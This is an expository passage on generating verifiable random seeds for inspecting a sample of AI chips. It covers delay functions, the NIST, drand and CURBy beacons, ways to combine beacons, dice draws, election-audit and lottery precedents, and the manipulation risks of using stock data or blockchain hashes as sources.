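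With N = 77 and a starting value of 2, successive squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, then 4 again, and the thousandth gives 9. (With a real N, hundreds of digits long, the results do not repeat within any practical time.) Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Dividing 2^1000 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves 16, so the answer is the remainder when 2^16 is divided by 77, which takes four squarings instead of a thousand. If the operator generated N and kept its factors, it could compute every seed instantly. The parties therefore have to create N without anyone learning its factors, or use a mathematical structure with no such secret instead. Bonneau gives the example of the blockchain Chia, which does its repeated squaring in structures called class groups.

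To let others check the result quickly, whoever does the squaring also publishes a short proof. Mondal, Rooparaghunath and Gupta (2023), in *Poster*, set out one version, due to Wesolowski. Say the starting number is x, the number of squarings is T and the claimed result is y. Hashing these values gives a prime number ℓ. Dividing 2^T by ℓ gives a whole number q and a remainder r, and the proof is π = x^q. The checker confirms that

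π^ℓ × x^r leaves the remainder y after division by N.

In the small example, with ℓ = 5, the remainder r is 1 and the proof π is 43. Instead of doing the thousand squarings, the checker computes 43^5 × 2 and gets the correct remainder, 9.

Choi and colleagues describe a variant called Bicorn, which goes back to commit-reveal but uses commitments that anybody can force open with about an hour of computing. If everyone opens promptly, there is no delay. If someone refuses, the others recover the missing value and get the same seed. The refuser can't change the result, but as Mondal and colleagues explain, it learns the result while the others are still computing. A refusing operator would therefore get about an hour's warning of which chips the inspectors will open.

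A delay can become necessary when half or more of the participants may cheat. Cleve's cheater has to compute its bit before deciding whether to quit, and a delay function makes that computation too slow. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Bonneau and three colleagues showed that any protocol that is fair despite a dishonest majority must contain some kind of delay function. In *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions*, Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026) proved the converse, that delay functions alone are enough for a fair coin flip even if all participants but one cheat. So an operator and an inspector who can neither punish a refusal nor find outsiders to trust will need a delay to get a fair draw.

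### Delay and faster hardware

An hour on the inspector's machine may be less on the operator's. If the operator's hardware is δ times as fast, it needs only T/δ for a computation that takes the inspector a time T. To try out even one value before contributions close, it has to finish within the window for sending values. The draw is therefore safe from manipulation as long as

T/δ is longer than the window.

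Shang and Chen (2026) estimate in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* that specialized hardware is 2 to 10 times faster. At ten times the speed, an operator could complete a one-hour delay in six minutes. With a ten-minute window, that would leave time to test a value, or many values at once on parallel machines. To prevent this, the delay would have to be longer than 100 minutes or the window shorter than six.

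Shang and Chen ask a different question, which is when an attack is worth its price. If fast hardware costs c per second to run, one computation costs c × T/δ, so an attack that earns V is unprofitable only if

T ≥ δ × V/c.

With δ = 3 and c = 5 cents per second, the required delay is 60 seconds for every dollar at stake. A $10 prize requires ten minutes and a $100 prize requires 100 minutes, so they consider the delays of a few seconds proposed for some blockchains unsafe. By the same formula, an escape worth $1 billion would require a delay of about 1,900 years.

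That figure is less alarming for a chip draw because their model gives the attacker the full reward for finishing at any time before the honest machine does. That assumption is reasonable for a trader who profits from early news, but an operator that finishes after the window has closed can't change the sample, even though it learns the sample early. The cost of an attack offers a chip draw practically no protection, so the parties should rely on the timing instead.

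Faster hardware still lets the operator learn the sample early, by T × (1 − 1/δ). With an hour's delay and hardware three times as fast, that is 40 minutes, which may be enough to swap a chip unless the operator has already had to stop moving chips. A longer delay protects better against manipulation but also lengthens this head start. The parties can limit both problems by shortening the window along with the delay. With a ten-second window and a ten-minute delay, the operator would need hardware 60 times as fast to influence the sample, and would learn it at most ten minutes early.

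## Using a public randomness beacon

The operator and the inspector can skip these exchanges if somebody else announces a random number that both accept. The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed such a service in 1983. In the simplest version, as Kelsey and colleagues summarize it, a *beacon* sends out a dated and signed random number at regular intervals, and people who distrust each other use it for tasks such as signing a contract. (In another version, for confidential disclosures, the beacon sends out a batch of public keys and later reveals the private key for only one of them.)

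A beacon removes the last-revealer problem between the two sides because neither of them sends anything, but both have to trust whoever runs it. Bonneau says attackers must be unable to predict, manipulate or block a beacon's outputs. The three beacons below differ a good deal in who could do each of these.

### NIST's beacon

NIST began its project in 2011, and the cryptographer Ron Rivest helped motivate it by pointing out that public randomness could be useful for auditing voting machines. A prototype went online in September 2013, and the current format followed in 2018. For the noon pulse, the steps are:

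1. In the last minute before noon, the beacon's computer takes 512 bits from each of at least two independent generators and hashes them together. The result is a *local value* that stays secret until 12:01.
2. The computer puts together the time, the pulse's serial number, the local value it prepared a minute earlier, the outputs of earlier pulses, and the hash of the new local value.
3. A separate tamper-resistant device, which holds the private key, signs all of this.
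4. The computer hashes everything, including the signature. That hash is the pulse's 512-bit output.

One good generator is enough to make the local value random. NIST's own beacon includes a quantum generator that works by detecting photons.

The earlier outputs in step 2 link the pulses in a hash chain. If anyone altered the pulse of 15 March, every later pulse would have to change too, and anybody who had kept a later one would notice. Checking the chain link by link is slow (there were over two million pulses between 2013 and 2018), so each pulse also includes the first output of the hour, day, month and year. With these shortcuts, a checker needs fewer than 200 pulses to connect any two dates 50 years apart.

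The format also allows an *outside value* that the beacon's staff cannot control, such as lottery results or the closing figure of a stock index. In one example from Kelsey and colleagues, a beacon fetches the noon output of the University of Chile's beacon each day and includes it in its own pulses from 15:00 UTC. Nobody, including the staff, could then compute those pulses before noon that day.

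In a chip draw, outside values would stop the operator from fitting its list to the pulse. The operator publishes H, the hash of the committing statement, on 8 March. If the beacon uses new outside values each day, nobody can know on 8 March what the pulse of 15 March will be. Outside values are optional, however, so both sides should check that the beacon they name uses them.

### What an insider could still do

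NIST's format comes with five *promises*, including that the beacon samples its generators only in the last minute and that it never releases a pulse early. Kelsey and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders generally cannot check whether the staff keep these promises, and they work out what could happen if part of the system were corrupt.

Corrupt software could ignore the generators and produce each local value by encrypting a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on). The values would look random, but anyone with the encryption key could predict them. The software could also have whole pulses signed in advance, up to the next outside value.

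The software could also choose outputs by trying one local value after another, having each candidate pulse signed, and publishing the one that gives the preferred sample. Kelsey and colleagues consider a signing device that can produce about a million signatures a minute. An insider helping the operator would need only about 12 tries to get a sample with no misused chips, and H would already have been public for a week. An insider helping the inspector could get two particular chips into the sample about a third of the time. Outside values do not prevent this, because one minute is long enough to make the necessary tries. A forced pause between signatures would slow the search, but outsiders could not tell whether NIST had installed one.

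Pulses can leak early even if the beacon's software works as intended. A tampered clock could run fast, so that the beacon produces a day's pulses in an hour, and then run slow until it shows the correct time again. If someone had also corrupted the database that receives the pulses, it could send them to an accomplice immediately and release them to the public on schedule.

An insider could also steal the signing key. A thief with access to the device, the staff's access cards and passphrases, and a copy of the encrypted key file might need less than a minute. A thief who also controlled the database could replace the chain from any date onward. Copies of the old pulses would expose the change, so Kelsey and colleagues suggest that outside archives store, for instance, the first pulse of each day.

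The reference document was also still a draft in 2025, although NIST had planned to finish it in 2022. An agreement that relies on it should attach the exact text.

### Drand's threshold signatures

Drand spreads trust over many organizations. The League of Entropy, a coalition of companies and academic groups, has run it since 2019. A Swiss association in Zug now looks after the League and the software, according to the Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography*.

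During setup, the participating computers, or nodes, jointly create a key pair. Each node gets a share of the private key, and nobody holds the whole key. In each round, every node uses its share to sign the same message. According to drand's documentation, anyone who collects enough of these partial signatures can combine them into one full signature, just as two points are enough to recover a straight line. The round's output is the SHA-256 hash of the full signature, and anyone can check the signature against the group's public key.

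In March 2025, according to Bonneau, drand had 20 nodes, needed 11 of them to sign, and produced 256 bits every 30 seconds. Membership changes over time. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) reported 23 nodes, and in July 2026 drand's *Join us as a partner!* reported 15 independent organizations but not how many nodes they ran. If some organizations run more than one node, fewer than 11 organizations could reach the threshold. Both sides should find out who runs each node, and in which country, before they name drand in a committing statement. They also have to name the chain and the round number, because drand runs a newer chain, quicknet, alongside the 30-second one.

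Drand's signature scheme, BLS, allows only one valid signature for each message and key, so the result is the same whichever 11 nodes contribute. The key therefore determines every future output from the start. According to drand's *Security Model*, 11 colluding nodes could compute every output of the chain in advance but could not change any of them. Ten colluding nodes could not predict any output, but they could stop the beacon by refusing to sign, because only ten others would be left.

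**An operator that can predict the beacon's output can still choose the sample**, even though nobody can choose the output. Suppose 11 nodes told the operator, before 8 March, what drand's output would be at noon on 15 March. The operator could try about a dozen slightly different chip lists, publish the H that leads to a clean sample, and leave no trace. Drand uses no outside values that would prevent this.

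The operator could also keep predicting the beacon's output indefinitely. Drand's developers recommend that nodes replace their shares often, which makes stolen shares useless to a thief who has fewer than 11. But the new shares belong to the same private key, so anyone who has already recovered that key can keep using it. Stopping them would require a new key, and therefore a new chain.

An attacker could also knock enough nodes offline to make its own signature the last one needed. It would then see the output first and could hold it back. Delaying the output would not change it, so the parties can remove the benefit of delay by agreeing to accept late outputs.

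Splitting a key among many organizations helps less if they all run the same faulty program. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a flaw in the version released in June 2024. A single rogue member could send commands in the name of other nodes, expelling nodes and lowering the threshold step by step until its own nodes were enough to recover the private key. Recovering the key was supposed to take 11 nodes. Reviewers had read all 70,000 lines of the update and missed the flaw. It remained for about eight months, until a League member reported it on 18 February 2025 and the developers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on any major installation, because many people would have noticed at once.

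Drand does seem reliable. The League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* page showed no downtime in the 90 days to 28 February 2026.

### CURBy's Bell test

The newest of the three is the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy), which NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder announced in June 2025. It takes its randomness from a *Bell test*, a physics experiment whose data can show that nobody knew the results beforehand.

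A game shows how this is possible. Two players in separate rooms each get a random question, 0 or 1, and must answer 0 or 1 before any signal could travel between the rooms. They win if their answers match, except when both questions are 1, when the answers must differ. Players who write down their answers in advance can satisfy at most three of the four combinations of questions, so they win at most 75% of the time in the long run. Players who measure pairs of entangled photons, which quantum physics links even at a distance, can win up to about 85% of the time. If the winning rate stays above 75% over many rounds, the answers cannot all have existed in advance.

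According to NIST, a crystal in CURBy produces the photon pairs, and optical fibers carry them to laboratories at opposite ends of a hall. Detectors there measure the photons 250,000 times a second. A program at the university turns millions of these results into 512 random bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (99.7%) succeeded. Scimex's *A cheat-proof random number generator* reports an average of 186 numbers a day, each taking between 207 and 328 seconds. In each run, the chance that the numbers were not perfectly random was below 1 in 18 quintillion, according to Zhao's *There's no cheating this random number generator*.

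Someone could still cheat when processing the raw results, so CURBy divides the work. One party runs the experiment, a second checks the results and extracts the random bits, and a third specifies how the second must do this, as Mitchell explains in *Trustworthy public randomness from loophole free Bell tests*. They record the steps in intertwined hash chains, in which the entries of one chain include hashes from the others. To change a recorded step, a cheater would have to change the other parties' records too. Peter Brown, quoted by Scimex, wrote that an outside party could control the output undetected only by compromising the measurement records and all the hash chains in several locations.

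The 1-in-18-quintillion figure accounts for the physics and the mathematics, but it holds only if the laboratory is honest. Outsiders see only a file of recorded results, so a laboratory could invent results with a suitable winning rate, use a secret key to make them look random, and pass the same statistical tests. NIST's project page describes Bell tests as giving assurance to the people who operate the experiment. The division of work limits what a dishonest laboratory could gain. If it has to publish the hash of its data before the third party gives its instructions, it cannot tell which 512 bits will come out unless the parties collude.

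The Bell test also cannot show that nobody read the finished bits before CURBy published them. CURBy failed in 20 of 7,454 attempts, so a draw based on a specified CURBy output would need its fallback rule about once in 370 times.

### How much outsiders can verify

Anyone can check that a NIST pulse has a valid signature, follows from the previous pulse, and matches the commitment from a minute earlier. If the pulse includes an outside value, anyone can also check that nobody computed the pulse before that value existed. But none of these checks shows that nobody chose the output or knew it in advance, and a chip draw depends on that. Bonneau writes that centralized beacons, such as NIST's, have "no verifiability whatsoever". Taken literally, that goes too far, but it seems right about the property a chip draw needs.

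Drand does better on one point, because checking its output against the group's public key proves that nobody chose it. The check cannot show whether 11 nodes have secretly pooled their shares, and Bonneau himself notes that attacks on such beacons are invisible. CURBy comes closest to proving that nobody knew the result beforehand, but the evidence is only convincing to people who trust the laboratory in Boulder.

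Quantum computers may eventually do better. Scientific American's *Quantum Randomness Could Create a Spoof-Proof Internet* reports on an experiment by JPMorganChase, the quantum computing firm Quantinuum and others. A user sends a quantum computer fresh problems that an ordinary computer could not solve in the time allowed. Fast, correct answers are evidence that nobody prepared them in advance, even if the user doesn't trust the machine's operator. But checking the answers takes supercomputers, and Bonneau still lists the method among the open questions.

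For now, a rival has to decide whether to trust the people who run the beacon. NIST is a US government agency. If Chinese inspectors used its pulse to select an American operator's chips, an insider at NIST could tell the operator in advance which chips would be drawn. If American inspectors used it on a Chinese operator, the insider could steer the sample toward the operator's most valuable cluster. China would have reason to distrust the beacon as long as it could not rule out such interference. A Chinese beacon would give the United States the same problem.

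### Combining two beacons, step by step

Each side can instead supply a beacon, and the parties can mix the outputs. Kelsey and colleagues give a procedure for two beacons that use NIST's format and publish on the minute. Suppose beacon A is American, beacon B is Chinese and built to the same format, and the committing statement names both beacons and noon on 15 March.

1. Between 12:00:00 and 12:00:45, the parties fetch both noon pulses and check them. Each contains an output and a commitment to the local value that the beacon will reveal a minute later. If either pulse is missing or invalid at 12:00:45, the parties abort the draw.
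2. Between 12:01 and 12:02, they fetch the next two pulses, which reveal the local values. Again they abort if either is missing or invalid.
3. They abort if either of the new pulses carries a flag meaning that the beacon has lost the value it committed to.
4. They check each local value against its commitment. If the two don't match, they abort and can publish the mismatch as evidence of misbehavior.
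5. They check that each 12:01 pulse follows directly from its noon pulse in the chain, and abort if it does not.
6. They compute

seed = hash(output A, output B, local value A, local value B, H).

The deadline in step 1 falls 15 seconds before either beacon may reveal its local value. By then the parties have both commitments, so neither beacon can choose its value based on the other's.

Suppose B is corrupt and A is honest. By 12:00:45, B has published its noon output and committed to a single local value. A's local value is 512 random bits that nobody at B knows, so whatever B committed to, every seed is still equally likely from B's point of view, and the operator's chance of a clean sample stays at 8.6%. The same holds if A is corrupt and B is honest. This protection fails if somebody at A leaks the local value before B publishes its noon pulse, because B can then try one value after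 another until it finds a favorable seed.

### How a dishonest beacon can veto the draw

At 12:01:00, A reveals its local value. If B's staff wait a few seconds, they can compute the seed and all 60 serial numbers before they publish B's pulse. If they dislike the sample, they can withhold the pulse, which aborts the draw under the rules. This is the last-revealer problem again, now with the beacons instead of the parties, and one such abort raises the operator's chance of escape to 17%.

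B's staff also have an easy excuse for skipping a pulse, because honestly run beacons skip pulses too, for example after a power failure. NIST's format requires a beacon to skip any pulse that is more than 15 seconds late.

Kelsey and colleagues left how to tolerate missing pulses to a later document. If the draw simply left out a missing value, B could choose between two seeds, one with its local value and one without, and the operator's chance of escape would again be 17%. The draw would at least finish, and B would get only one extra try.

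B has already committed to its local value, so it is better to let the draw wait and use that value whenever B reveals it. If the operator's government runs B and never reveals the value, the rules can treat this as a refusal to be inspected. That seems fair for a government beacon, but less fair for a university beacon whose computer really has lost the value.

A delay function also works. Bonneau warns that combining protocols is tricky because the last one can subvert the others, but says delay functions fix this. If computing the seed takes an hour, B's staff have to publish or skip the pulse before they know which would help them. If they skip it, the parties can safely continue without B.

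### Neutral beacons and the parties' own values

The parties can add a third beacon from a neutral country, such as Chile's, which follows NIST's format. This helps a third country that fears collusion between the two sides, because one honest beacon is enough to protect the seed. Under the abort rule, however, each extra beacon adds another possible veto and more accidental failures. If each of three beacons missed one pulse in a thousand, about 0.6% of draws would fail by chance, and an occasional deliberate abort could pass as one of these failures.

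The neutral beacon can remove the veto if it publishes last. Suppose the two national beacons publish at 12:00 and 12:01, and the seed also includes drand's output from 12:05. When B's staff decide whether to hold back the 12:01 pulse, they do not yet know the seed, so holding it back gains them nothing. They would need 11 drand nodes on their side to get the veto back. Drand is suitable as the last beacon because its nodes cannot choose the output. If a beacon in NIST's format published last, an insider there would know all the other values and need only about 12 tries to find an output that produced a favorable seed.

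Whether drand is neutral depends on who runs the nodes. If 11 of the 20 were in countries allied with one side, that side's government might be able to put pressure on them. Drand's software is open source, so the parties could also set up a network of their own. Say each side names five nodes and they agree on five neutral ones:

| Signatures needed, out of 15 | To predict the outputs, one side needs | To stop the beacon, one side needs |
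|---|---|---|
| 8 | Its own five nodes and three neutral ones | Its own five nodes and three neutral ones |
| 11 | Its own five nodes, all five neutral ones and one of the rival's | Its own five nodes |

The higher threshold protects much better against prediction, but it lets either side stop the draw alone. It still looks like the better choice if the rules specify a fallback for a stopped draw, because a stoppage is visible, while one side could predict the draw without the other knowing.

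A government that distrusts every beacon can contribute a random value of its own, which protects it about as well as a national beacon would and costs almost nothing. The four-message draw between operator and inspector fits well in front of a drand output:

1. On 8 March, both sides publish H.
2. At 11:00 on 15 March, the operator commits to a random value y. The inspector then generates a random value x and commits to it.
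3. At 11:20, the operator opens y.
4. At 11:40, the inspector opens x.
5. At 12:00, drand publishes its output, and anyone can compute seed = hash(H, x, y, drand output).

If the organizations running drand are honest, neither party knows anything about the sample before noon. Neither would gain anything by refusing to open its commitment, and even if the chip operator and the inspector collude, they cannot arrange a clean sample.

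Suppose drand's nodes are corrupt and tell the operator every future output. The operator still cannot fit its list to the seed, because the inspector's x does not exist yet on 8 March. It also has to open y before it sees x, so its chance of escape stays at 8.6%. If the corrupt nodes help the inspector instead, the inspector can at worst delay opening x, and a late opening still counts. Somebody could arrange a sample only by corrupting drand and also getting the operator and the inspector to collude.

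### Factoring records and quantum computers

The worked example in NIST's format signs pulses with 4,096-bit RSA, which is secure only while nobody can factor the 4,096-bit number in the public key. The public factoring records set in 2026 were for numbers under 900 bits. By the usual estimate, factoring a 4,096-bit number with the same method would take more than 10^22 times as much work, so those records do not threaten such keys. Drand's BLS signatures do not depend on factoring.

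A large enough quantum computer would break both, because it could also solve the elliptic-curve problem behind BLS. Kelsey and colleagues mention quantum-resistant signatures only as a possible later addition to the format.

Breaking the signature scheme would do more damage to drand than to NIST's beacon. Someone who could forge NIST's signature could forge a pulse but could not predict the real ones, because their randomness comes from the generators. Anyone with a copy of the real pulse could expose the forgery. With drand, the random number is the hash of the signature, so anyone who worked out the group's private key could compute every future output without help from any node. A draw completed before the break would remain valid if outsiders had kept dated copies of H and the pulse.

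## Dice, lottery machines, share prices and blockchains as sources

Both sides need a network connection to use a beacon, and some trust in the people who run the beacon. A data center that does confidential work may have no outside connection, and some officials will not accept a number from a machine they cannot examine. The two sides can instead throw dice in the same room.

### A dice draw with both sides present

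A ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9 gives one random digit per throw, or about 3.3 bits. Twenty throws give about 66 bits, which means 10^20 possible seeds. A draw for the chips could run like this:

1. Both sides sign a printed copy of H, the hash of the committing statement.
2. Each side brings 20 dice from its own supplier, in a clear box with 20 numbered compartments and one die in each.
3. Both sides shake their boxes, set them down at the same moment and do not touch them again.
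4. One person from each side reads the 40 digits aloud in order. Both sides write them down and sign the sheet while a camera films the dice.
5. Each side types the digits into its own offline laptop and computes seed = hash(H, operator's digits, inspector's digits). The two laptops must name the same 60 chips.

As in commit-reveal, the result is random as long as one side is honest, so loaded dice in one box don't bias it. The numbered compartments fix the order of the digits, so nobody can rearrange them to get a different sample.

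The boxes have to come down together because of the last-revealer problem. If the operator could see 39 digits and then set the last die by sleight of hand, it could choose among ten samples, and the chance that at least one of them misses every misused chip would be 59%. Winning an argument about whether a tilted die shows a 3 or an 8 would help it as much as a redraw. **Both sides should keep computers and phones out of the room until they have signed the sheet**, because without them nobody can compute SHA-256 and work out which digits to argue for.

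The program should treat the digits as text, because reading them as a number would drop any leading zero and produce a different sample.

### Dice alone, or dice and a program

Cordero, Wagner and Dill (2006) proposed using dice, without any computer program, to choose which precincts to recount by hand after an election. They assumed that officials would be unwilling or unable to use cryptographic software properly. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes a simplified version with one die for each digit of the precinct's number. Officials throw the dice together, look up the precinct, and throw again for the next one.

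For 100,000 chips, this takes five dice and 60 throws. At five seconds a throw, that would take five minutes. About one in 57 of these 60-throw draws would repeat a number and need an extra throw. This is quick enough to make dice practical for a sample of this size.

If the dice digits pick the rows directly, a single bad die biases the sample. Suppose the operator lists all 4,000 misused chips in the first 10,000 rows, and the die for the first digit shows 0 only 4% of the time instead of 10%. The operator's chance of escaping detection rises from 8.6% to 38%. The sample would include two or three chips from those rows instead of six, but fair dice produce that result often enough that it wouldn't prove the die was bad. If the digits are only used as input to a hash, the same die makes almost no difference.

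Calandrino and colleagues list several ways to cheat with dice, including swapping in crooked ones and putting glue on one side. Testing the dice beforehand does not help much, because nobody can prove the dice on the table are the ones they tested, and the first person to test them could tamper with them. Casinos use special tables and extra rules to limit these tricks.

They proposed that each participant privately throw five ten-sided dice ten times, write down the 50 digits, and seal the sheet in a signed envelope. The envelopes go into a transparent locked box, and officials later open them in public and hash all the digits into a seed. One honest sheet is enough to make the seed unpredictable. Such a sheet holds up to 166 bits of randomness, and would still hold about 79 if each die could show only three of its ten numbers.

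This is commit-reveal on paper. Its advantage over the electronic version is that nobody can withhold their envelope once it is in the box. But anyone who secretly opened the other envelopes before sealing their own could choose the sample, so both sides should put their envelopes in at the same time and watch the box until they open it.

Throwing too few dice also weakens a draw. If the seed is only three digits, there are just 1,000 possible samples, and about 55,000 of the 100,000 rows appear in none of them. An operator that knows the program can list its misused chips in those rows. With four digits, it can still find rows that give it about a 55% chance of escape. *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* (2009) describes a similar weakness in election audits that use tables of random numbers. With 20 dice, there are 10^20 possible seeds, and computing all their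 samples would take over 3,000 years at a billion a second. Including H in the seed also prevents the operator from choosing rows this way.

### Twenty dice in American election audits

Several American states now start their election audits by rolling dice. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result and keep going until the evidence for that result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot.

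Random selection in election audits used to be looser. Cordero (2006) reported in *Election Audits* that none of the states that required audits specified how to make the selection. Counties chose their own methods, which often defeated the purpose. Some election officials were also wary of dice because they feared an association with gambling.

Colorado has used risk-limiting audits since 2017, and its rules now cover most of what a committing statement would. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), the steps are:

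- On the tenth day after the election, each county sends the state a list of its ballots and the list's hash. Most counties also send the machine's reading of every ballot, with its own hash.
- On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting, which it must announce at least a week ahead. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns throwing a ten-sided die, at least 20 times.
- The state publishes the digits immediately and enters them into a program based on SHA-256.
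- By midnight, it publishes the list of ballots to examine.

The public could also watch the November 2025 draw online, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025). The state published each throw and the resulting seed, 54023377576816319259, in *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The selection software is open source, so anyone with the ballot lists can repeat the selection.

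Rival states would need to tighten two details of Colorado's procedure. The rule does not require Colorado to publish the hashes before the draw, so outsiders have to trust that the lists came first. The dice are also thrown one at a time, so whoever throws the last one already knows the other digits.

Throwing 20 dice has become something of a convention in election audits elsewhere. Pennsylvania officials threw 20 to pick batches of ballots, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania’s election audit starts with a roll of the dice* (2023). In November 2026, randomly picked state employees in Georgia threw 20 for audits in 20 counties, WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported.

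Texas used 20 dice the same month for its first statewide audit. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes two critics who wanted every ballot counted by hand, one of whom wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". They objected to checking only a sample, and no source of randomness can fix that. Watching the dice roll will therefore not persuade a government that rejects sampling.

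### Brazil's public lottery for audits

Brazil used a lottery to decide which local governments to audit. A hand-picked list could easily have looked like an attack on the opposition. The program began in 2003 under the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), the federal audit agency. According to *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2011), the CGU drew municipalities several times a year with the machinery of a popular national lottery and broadcast the results on television. It held a separate draw for each state, and at the time of the paper, recent rounds had each picked 60 municipalities. J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials, reports that the CGU invited the press, political parties and the public to witness the draws.

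All municipalities with up to 500,000 inhabitants could be drawn in Brazil's audit lottery, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*. A municipality's chance of being drawn was 1.3% in any one lottery and 8.6% to 26.4% over a mayor's term, depending on the state. Auditors compared the accounts of each municipality drawn with its actual spending, checked that public services existed, and published their findings.

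The audits reduced corruption. By 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits. Because the lottery decided who was audited, researchers could compare municipalities already audited with similar ones facing their first audit. Those with a past audit had 7.9% fewer acts of corruption. Most of the effect seems to have come from fear of prosecution.

Zamboni and Litschig directly tested the effect of threatening an audit. In May 2009, the CGU told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their yearly risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points. The quality of health services did not measurably change, and Zamboni and Litschig suggest this was because auditors could rarely prove that a clinic had closed early and the penalty was at most the loss of a job. If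 the same holds for chips, the draw will deter misuse only when a usage record gives clear proof and the operator faces a serious penalty.

These results are about corruption and do not show whether mayors trusted the lottery. The government also kept some choices for itself. Under the Controladoria-Geral da União's *Portaria No 2.008, de 7 de agosto de 2015* (2015), an official decides for each cycle which local governments are eligible, how many to audit, and whether to use a public lottery or a published scoring of their weaknesses. The official can therefore still influence who gets audited by dropping the lottery for a cycle.

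### Two draws that failed

The US draft lottery of 1 December 1969 set the order in which young men would be called up for the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 birthdays into capsules, loaded them month by month, mixed them badly, and drew them by hand from a deep glass bowl on live television. December birthdays, which had gone in last, tended to come out early. Their average place in the order was about 122, compared with 201 for January birthdays and an expected 183.5. Fewer than one in 10,000 fair lotteries would show a trend this strong over the year.

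Nobody noticed the pattern during the broadcast, but statisticians found it within weeks by analyzing the published results. For the next lottery, officials used two drums, one for dates and one for numbers, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) supplied random orders for loading them.

The statisticians could find the flaw because the lottery had ranked all 366 dates. A draw of 60 chips from 100,000 leaves far less evidence, so the parties cannot rely on detecting poor mixing afterwards. Dice and a hash avoid this problem because they need no mixing.

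In the 2004 presidential recount in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, officials were supposed to count a random 3% of the ballots by hand. If the totals matched the machine count, machines could recount the rest, but a mismatch could mean weeks of counting by hand. To avoid this, election workers secretly counted some precincts beforehand and presented ones that matched as the random sample.

Observers for the candidates who had requested the recount suspected that somebody had sorted the ballots in advance, and they complained. A special prosecutor from another county took the case, and in January 2007 a jury convicted two of the workers. Prosecutors did not claim that the shortcut had changed the election result. The workers apparently just wanted to go home sooner, so people may rig a draw even when they have nothing to hide. Throwing dice in front of the observers would have prevented the rigging.

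### Closing prices and trading volumes

Stock markets and blockchains produce unpredictable numbers every day, and anyone can look them up. They resemble free randomness beacons, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Bonneau calls them implicit beacons and considers their security guarantees unclear.

Suppose the seed comes from the number of shares traded in 12 named stocks, as in the IETF's committee draw. Buying one extra share changes one of the totals, and with it the entire sample. If the operator could trade last, knowing every other total, it could choose among 50 samples by buying 0 to 49 shares. The chance that at least one would be clean is 99%. At $100 a share, this would cost at most $4,900, and the operator could sell the shares the next day.

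In practice, the operator would have to compute the samples and place its order in the last instant of trading, with nobody trading after it. That seems close to impossible for an outsider if the stocks are heavily traded. It is easier with a stock that few people trade, and easier still for someone inside the exchange who can see or alter the figures before publication.

Closing prices are harder to influence. Trading one share rarely moves a large company's closing price, so an attacker would need an order big enough to shift it by a cent and would risk losing money on the trade. Prices contain less randomness, though. If only the last digit of each price is unpredictable, it takes 20 stocks to match 20 dice.

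The committing statement must also specify which source's figures will be used. Otherwise, two honest people could compute different samples from the same day's trading, because data providers can report different volumes for the same stock, exchanges correct errors later, and some price histories change after a dividend or a stock split.

### Bitcoin block hashes

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers extend one block at a time. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to produce the next block, which takes about ten minutes on average. Each block has a hash that nobody can predict, so the parties could name a future block by its number and use its hash in the seed.

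A miner that finds the named block sees its hash first. If the miner dislikes the sample that the hash would select, it can discard the block and wait for another to be mined, but it loses the reward. Since 2024, the reward has been 3.125 bitcoins ($250,000 at $80,000 per bitcoin) plus fees.

Suppose a miner working for the operator has a share *a* of the world's mining power and throws away every block that leads to an unwelcome sample. If a single draw is clean with probability p, the operator's chance of escape becomes

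p / (1 − a(1 − p)).

A miner with 30% of the mining power can raise the chance this way from 8.6% to about 12%, at an average cost of about $95,000 in lost rewards. If the operator could bribe every miner, it would need them to discard about 11 blocks on average, which would cost roughly $2.7 million. That is cheap if escape is worth $1 billion, but everybody would see that the named block was nearly two hours late.

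Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, rate Bitcoin hashes low to medium for resistance to manipulation. In their own design, participants commit to secret values, and the seed combines these with the hash of a block produced after the deadline for revealing them. Participants therefore gain nothing by refusing to reveal their values, much as when a neutral beacon publishes last. They acknowledge that a powerful block producer could still interfere, and suggest hashing several consecutive blocks together. This would help little against a miner that discards blocks, because whoever finds the last block still sees the result before deciding whether to publish it.

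### Ethereum's built-in randomness

Ethereum's blocks come from *validators* rather than miners. Validators put down a deposit of ether, Ethereum's currency, and the network picks one of them to propose a block for each 12-second interval. Since 2020, each proposer has also contributed a value to a running random number called RANDAO, which the network uses to pick later proposers.

The proposer cannot choose its value, because the value is determined by its private key and others can check it. But the proposer can withhold its block, which leaves the random number unchanged. The last proposer before the draw can therefore choose between two samples, and if that proposer is on the operator's side, the operator has a 17% chance of escaping detection. Somebody who controls the last three proposers can choose among eight samples, which raises that chance to 51%.

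Withholding a block on Ethereum costs the proposer the block reward, which is usually a small fraction of one ether and far less than Bitcoin's. Proposers are also known several minutes ahead, which gives an operator time to approach them.

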